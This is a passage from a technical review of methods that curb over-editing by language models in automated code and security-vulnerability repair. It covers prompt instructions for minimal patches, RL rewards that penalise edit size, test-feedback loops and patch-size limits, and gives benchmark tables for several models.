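These studies measured verdicts rather than repairs. The closest thing to direct evidence is the ablation in *Verify Before You Fix*, where trying to exploit each suspected flaw prevented about 57% of unnecessary repairs. In a similar test, Klieber and colleagues had a model write programs to trigger each suspected flaw, and a validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm.

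If a loop like SecureFixAgent's screened the alerts once and left the dismissed ones out of later reports, it would also stop presenting the same false alarm in every round.

### Asking the model to preserve code

Screening doesn't stop a model from over-editing when the alert is real. The easiest remedy is to tell the model to leave the rest of the code alone. Zhu and colleagues tested this on their benchmark of damaged Python functions by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of the request.

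Across the 50 settings, the average excess edit distance fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and added complexity fell by 27%. The pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, a gain of 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1). Excess edit distance fell in every setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Excess without the clause | Excess with it | Pass rate without | Pass rate with |
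|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.232 | 0.171 | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 High | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |

The clause narrowed the gap between models, but GPT-5.5 High with the clause still had about twice the excess that Claude Opus 4.7 High had without it. The higher pass rate is probably due to models changing less code and so having fewer chances to break it.

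Zhu and colleagues also tried stricter wordings on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B.

| Instruction | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit cut excess editing by four-fifths and barely reduced correctness. However, none of the benchmark's minimal repairs touches more than two lines, so the limit never ruled out the right answer. A security flaw may need a longer repair, which the limit could rule out.

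Such instructions were less reliable in other experiments. *QiMeng-PRepair* added a request for minimal changes to GPT-4's prompt. On Python, the share of repairs that passed and were no larger than the reference fix rose from 52.2% to 62.6%. On Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, it rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the overall pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%.

Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B to fix real Java bugs "with the minimal change". With this instruction, the pass rate rose from 5.8% to 8.3%. The average edit grew slightly, from 142.9 to 148.6 characters, but the median shrank from 113 to 104.5. Each average covers only the bugs the model fixed with that prompt, so the model may have fixed some bugs that needed larger edits when given the instruction.

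GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder are old, and the newer models in Zhu and colleagues' trial responded more consistently. But such an instruction can still leave a lot of unnecessary code, as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*.

### Training that rewards small edits

Developers often train coding models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each task, a formula called the reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward depends only on whether a repair passes its tests, a large rewrite scores as well as a one-word fix.

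*QiMeng-PRepair* shows that this kind of training can make over-editing worse. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B once with a reward for correctness alone and once with a reward that also favoured small edits. In the table, a repair counts as "small" if it passed and changed no more lines than the reference fix.

| Training | Python, passes | Python, passes and small | Verilog, passes | Verilog, passes and small |
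|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training on correctness alone fixed more bugs, but by the end of training only about one in eight of the passing Verilog repairs was small. With the other reward, nearly all the passing repairs were small, and the pass rate was no lower. The Verilog result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers created both the training and test bugs by damaging programs from the same collection.

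The reward for each attempt was:

```
reward = 1 − β × P    if the repair passes
reward = 0            if it fails
```

P lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when a repair changes more than the model's other passing repairs of the same program, so the formula doesn't need a known minimal repair. The penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts passed, so the model had to learn to fix a bug before the size of its edit could lower its score. With β at 0.05, a passing repair always scored at least 0.95. Raising β to 0.25 lowered the Python pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%.

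Zhu and colleagues used a harsher formula, in which E(M) is the excess edit distance:

```
r(M) = 0.1 − E(M)    if the repair passes
r(M) = −0.2          if it fails
```

For the `count_adults` function, the minimal repair scores 0.1. The version with the extra `None` check has an excess of 0.26 and scores −0.16. The version that replaces the body with a call to `sum` has an excess of 0.61 and scores −0.51. Any passing repair with an excess above 0.3, including this one, scores lower than a failed repair. That is reasonable when the minimal repair is known, but it also penalises valid alternative fixes.

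They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,141 damaged programs and compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. The next table shows results on 20 kinds of damage that did not appear in training. The last column is the change in score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the model scored 32.6% before this training.

| Training method | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Change in general coding score |
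|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the minimal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitate the model's own smallest passing repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with the formula above | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model that imitated minimal repairs had passed 93.2% of the tasks with familiar kinds of damage, so it seems to have learned to undo those particular changes. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of correctness and small edits. When the researchers rewarded correctness alone, the pass rate was 73.5% and the excess was 0.189, which fits the finding in *QiMeng-PRepair*.

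The training also led to smaller edits on real bugs in Java, a language it didn't include. The trained 4-billion-parameter model changed an average of 35 tokens per passing repair, down from 52, and its pass rate was almost unchanged (7.0%, from 7.4%). Because the model fixed so few bugs, this is only weak evidence about practical repair.

Yang and colleagues developed PAFT, which trains a model without reinforcement learning. The model learns from 1,535 pairs of buggy and fixed programs by predicting the fixed version token by token. PAFT gives double weight to the tokens that both versions share, so training penalises mistakes more heavily in code that shouldn't change. On the Java bugs, DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate rose from 5.8% to 10.1% and its average edit fell from 142.9 to 80.7 characters.

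Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs had already cut the average edit to 93.5 characters, so the extra weight doesn't account for the whole improvement. When only the weight changed, doubling it cut the average edit from 111.2 to 80.7 characters and raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1%. Quadrupling it cut the average edit only to 106.9 characters, and the pass rate was 8.2%.

All three groups trained open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and none trained or tested on security flaws specifically. A team that buys access to a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, so the instruction may be its only option.

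### Running the patched program

*A Case Study of LLM for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Kulsum, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was an early trial of feedback from running code. Its tool, VRpilot, prompted GPT-3.5 to reason about a flaw and write a patch. VRpilot then compiled the program and ran its functional tests, along with security tests that used a sanitizer. If anything failed, it sent the error back to the model, up to four times.

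The researchers removed the reasoning step, the feedback or both, then measured what share of the patches for ten flaws in C programs passed every test.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reasoning step | 23% | 35% |
| With the reasoning step | 34% | 64% |

Feedback clearly helped GPT-3.5 pass the tests, but the same tests provided the feedback and decided whether a patch had succeeded. Kulsum and colleagues inspected samples of passing patches for seven of the flaws and found that on average 57% were correct, with none correct for two of the flaws. One of these two flaws made LibTIFF, an image library, crash when a file specified too many bits. The error message mentioned a 64-bit type, so the model set the limit at 64, while the developers had chosen 16. The study didn't measure patch size or look for surplus code.

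*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* did look for surplus code. The paper describes Kumushi, a 2026 system that collects evidence about where a flaw originates and gives it to a repair agent. After each edit, Kumushi compiles the program, replays the proof of concept (PoC) and runs the project's tests. It returns any failure to the agent and stops at the first patch that passes all three checks.

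The researchers compared Kumushi with OpenAI's Codex on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, using GPT-5.2 for both. They also fuzzed each patched program for 12 hours to look for other inputs that crashed it. Kumushi produced 152 patches that passed every check, and Codex produced 153. Three reviewers then examined each of these patches for changes unrelated to the flaw, such as reformatting or refactoring a nearby function.

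| System | Patches that passed | With unrelated changes | Repaired the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumushi | 152 | 43 (28.3%) | 129 (84.9%) |
| Codex | 153 | 33 (21.6%) | 119 (77.8%) |

About a quarter of the patches therefore contained unrelated changes, even after passing much stricter checks than a re-scan. The trial had no unchecked patches for comparison, so it can't show whether running the program reduces such changes. The difference between the two systems is small enough to be due to chance.

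Unrelated changes were not a sign of a bad repair, as they appeared in 29.5% of Kumushi's root-cause repairs and 21.7% of its patches that only treated a symptom. Where both systems had a passing patch, the reviewers, who were told to put correctness ahead of tidiness, preferred Kumushi's for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and judged the other 37 equal.

Compiling, replaying an exploit and running tests can catch unnecessary code only if it breaks something they check. Like a re-scan, they can't detect unnecessary code that is harmless.

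A system could add a clean-up step that discards any block the checks don't need, using the block-removal method with which Goel and colleagues measured over-editing. This is risky for security patches because it can remove necessary code that the tests don't cover. Suppose a correct repair protects two routes to the same flaw and the PoC uses only one. The clean-up would delete the protection on the other route, because the PoC would still fail without it.

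### Limiting the size of a patch

A system could also reject any patch above a certain size, but repair systems generally don't. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on 19 flaws in Java projects. In their sample prompt, they instruct the model to fix only the vulnerability and use the "fewest lines of code possible". But their validation step rejects a patch only if the program doesn't compile, fails its functional tests or still crashes on the exploit, so a patch of any length can pass. The prompt also requires the model to return each changed function in full, which gives it an opportunity to rewrite code it should have left alone.

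SecureFixAgent, CodeCureAgent and Kumushi don't limit patch size either. *Verify Before You Fix* describes a check on where a patch makes changes, but not on their size. The closest equivalents to a size limit are used in training and evaluation, such as Zhu and colleagues' reward formula.

A limit is hard to choose without knowing the minimal repair. The reference fixes in Yang and colleagues' training data have a median size of 11 added or deleted lines, and a five-line limit would reject 71% of them. These are fixes to programming exercises, and some may be larger than necessary, but fixes to flaws in real projects can also be long. All six flaws in the FLAWED study needed changes to several files, functions or code paths.

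A size limit could also favour the wrong patch. One flaw in VRpilot's trial let the XML library libxml2 read past the end of its input. The developers fixed it by adding a variable to track how much input remained and using it in later checks, which Kulsum and colleagues describe as a substantial change. VRpilot's patches for the flaw passed the tests 40% of the time, but none of those the researchers inspected was correct. In a loop with a tight size limit, a model that had found the developers' fix might have to replace it with a short guard at the point of the crash. Such guards were already the most common failure among the PatchBench patches that stopped the PoC.

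A less strict option is to generate several patches and choose the smallest one that passes. Yang and colleagues estimated the effect by taking the smallest passing repair from ten attempts at each Java bug. This reduced the average edit from 142.9 to 95.5 characters for DeepSeek-Coder without PAFT training, and from 80.7 to 48.9 with it. The method needs no fixed limit, so a long repair can still be chosen if nothing shorter passes. But if the only test is a single PoC, the smallest passing patch may well be a guard that blocks only that input.
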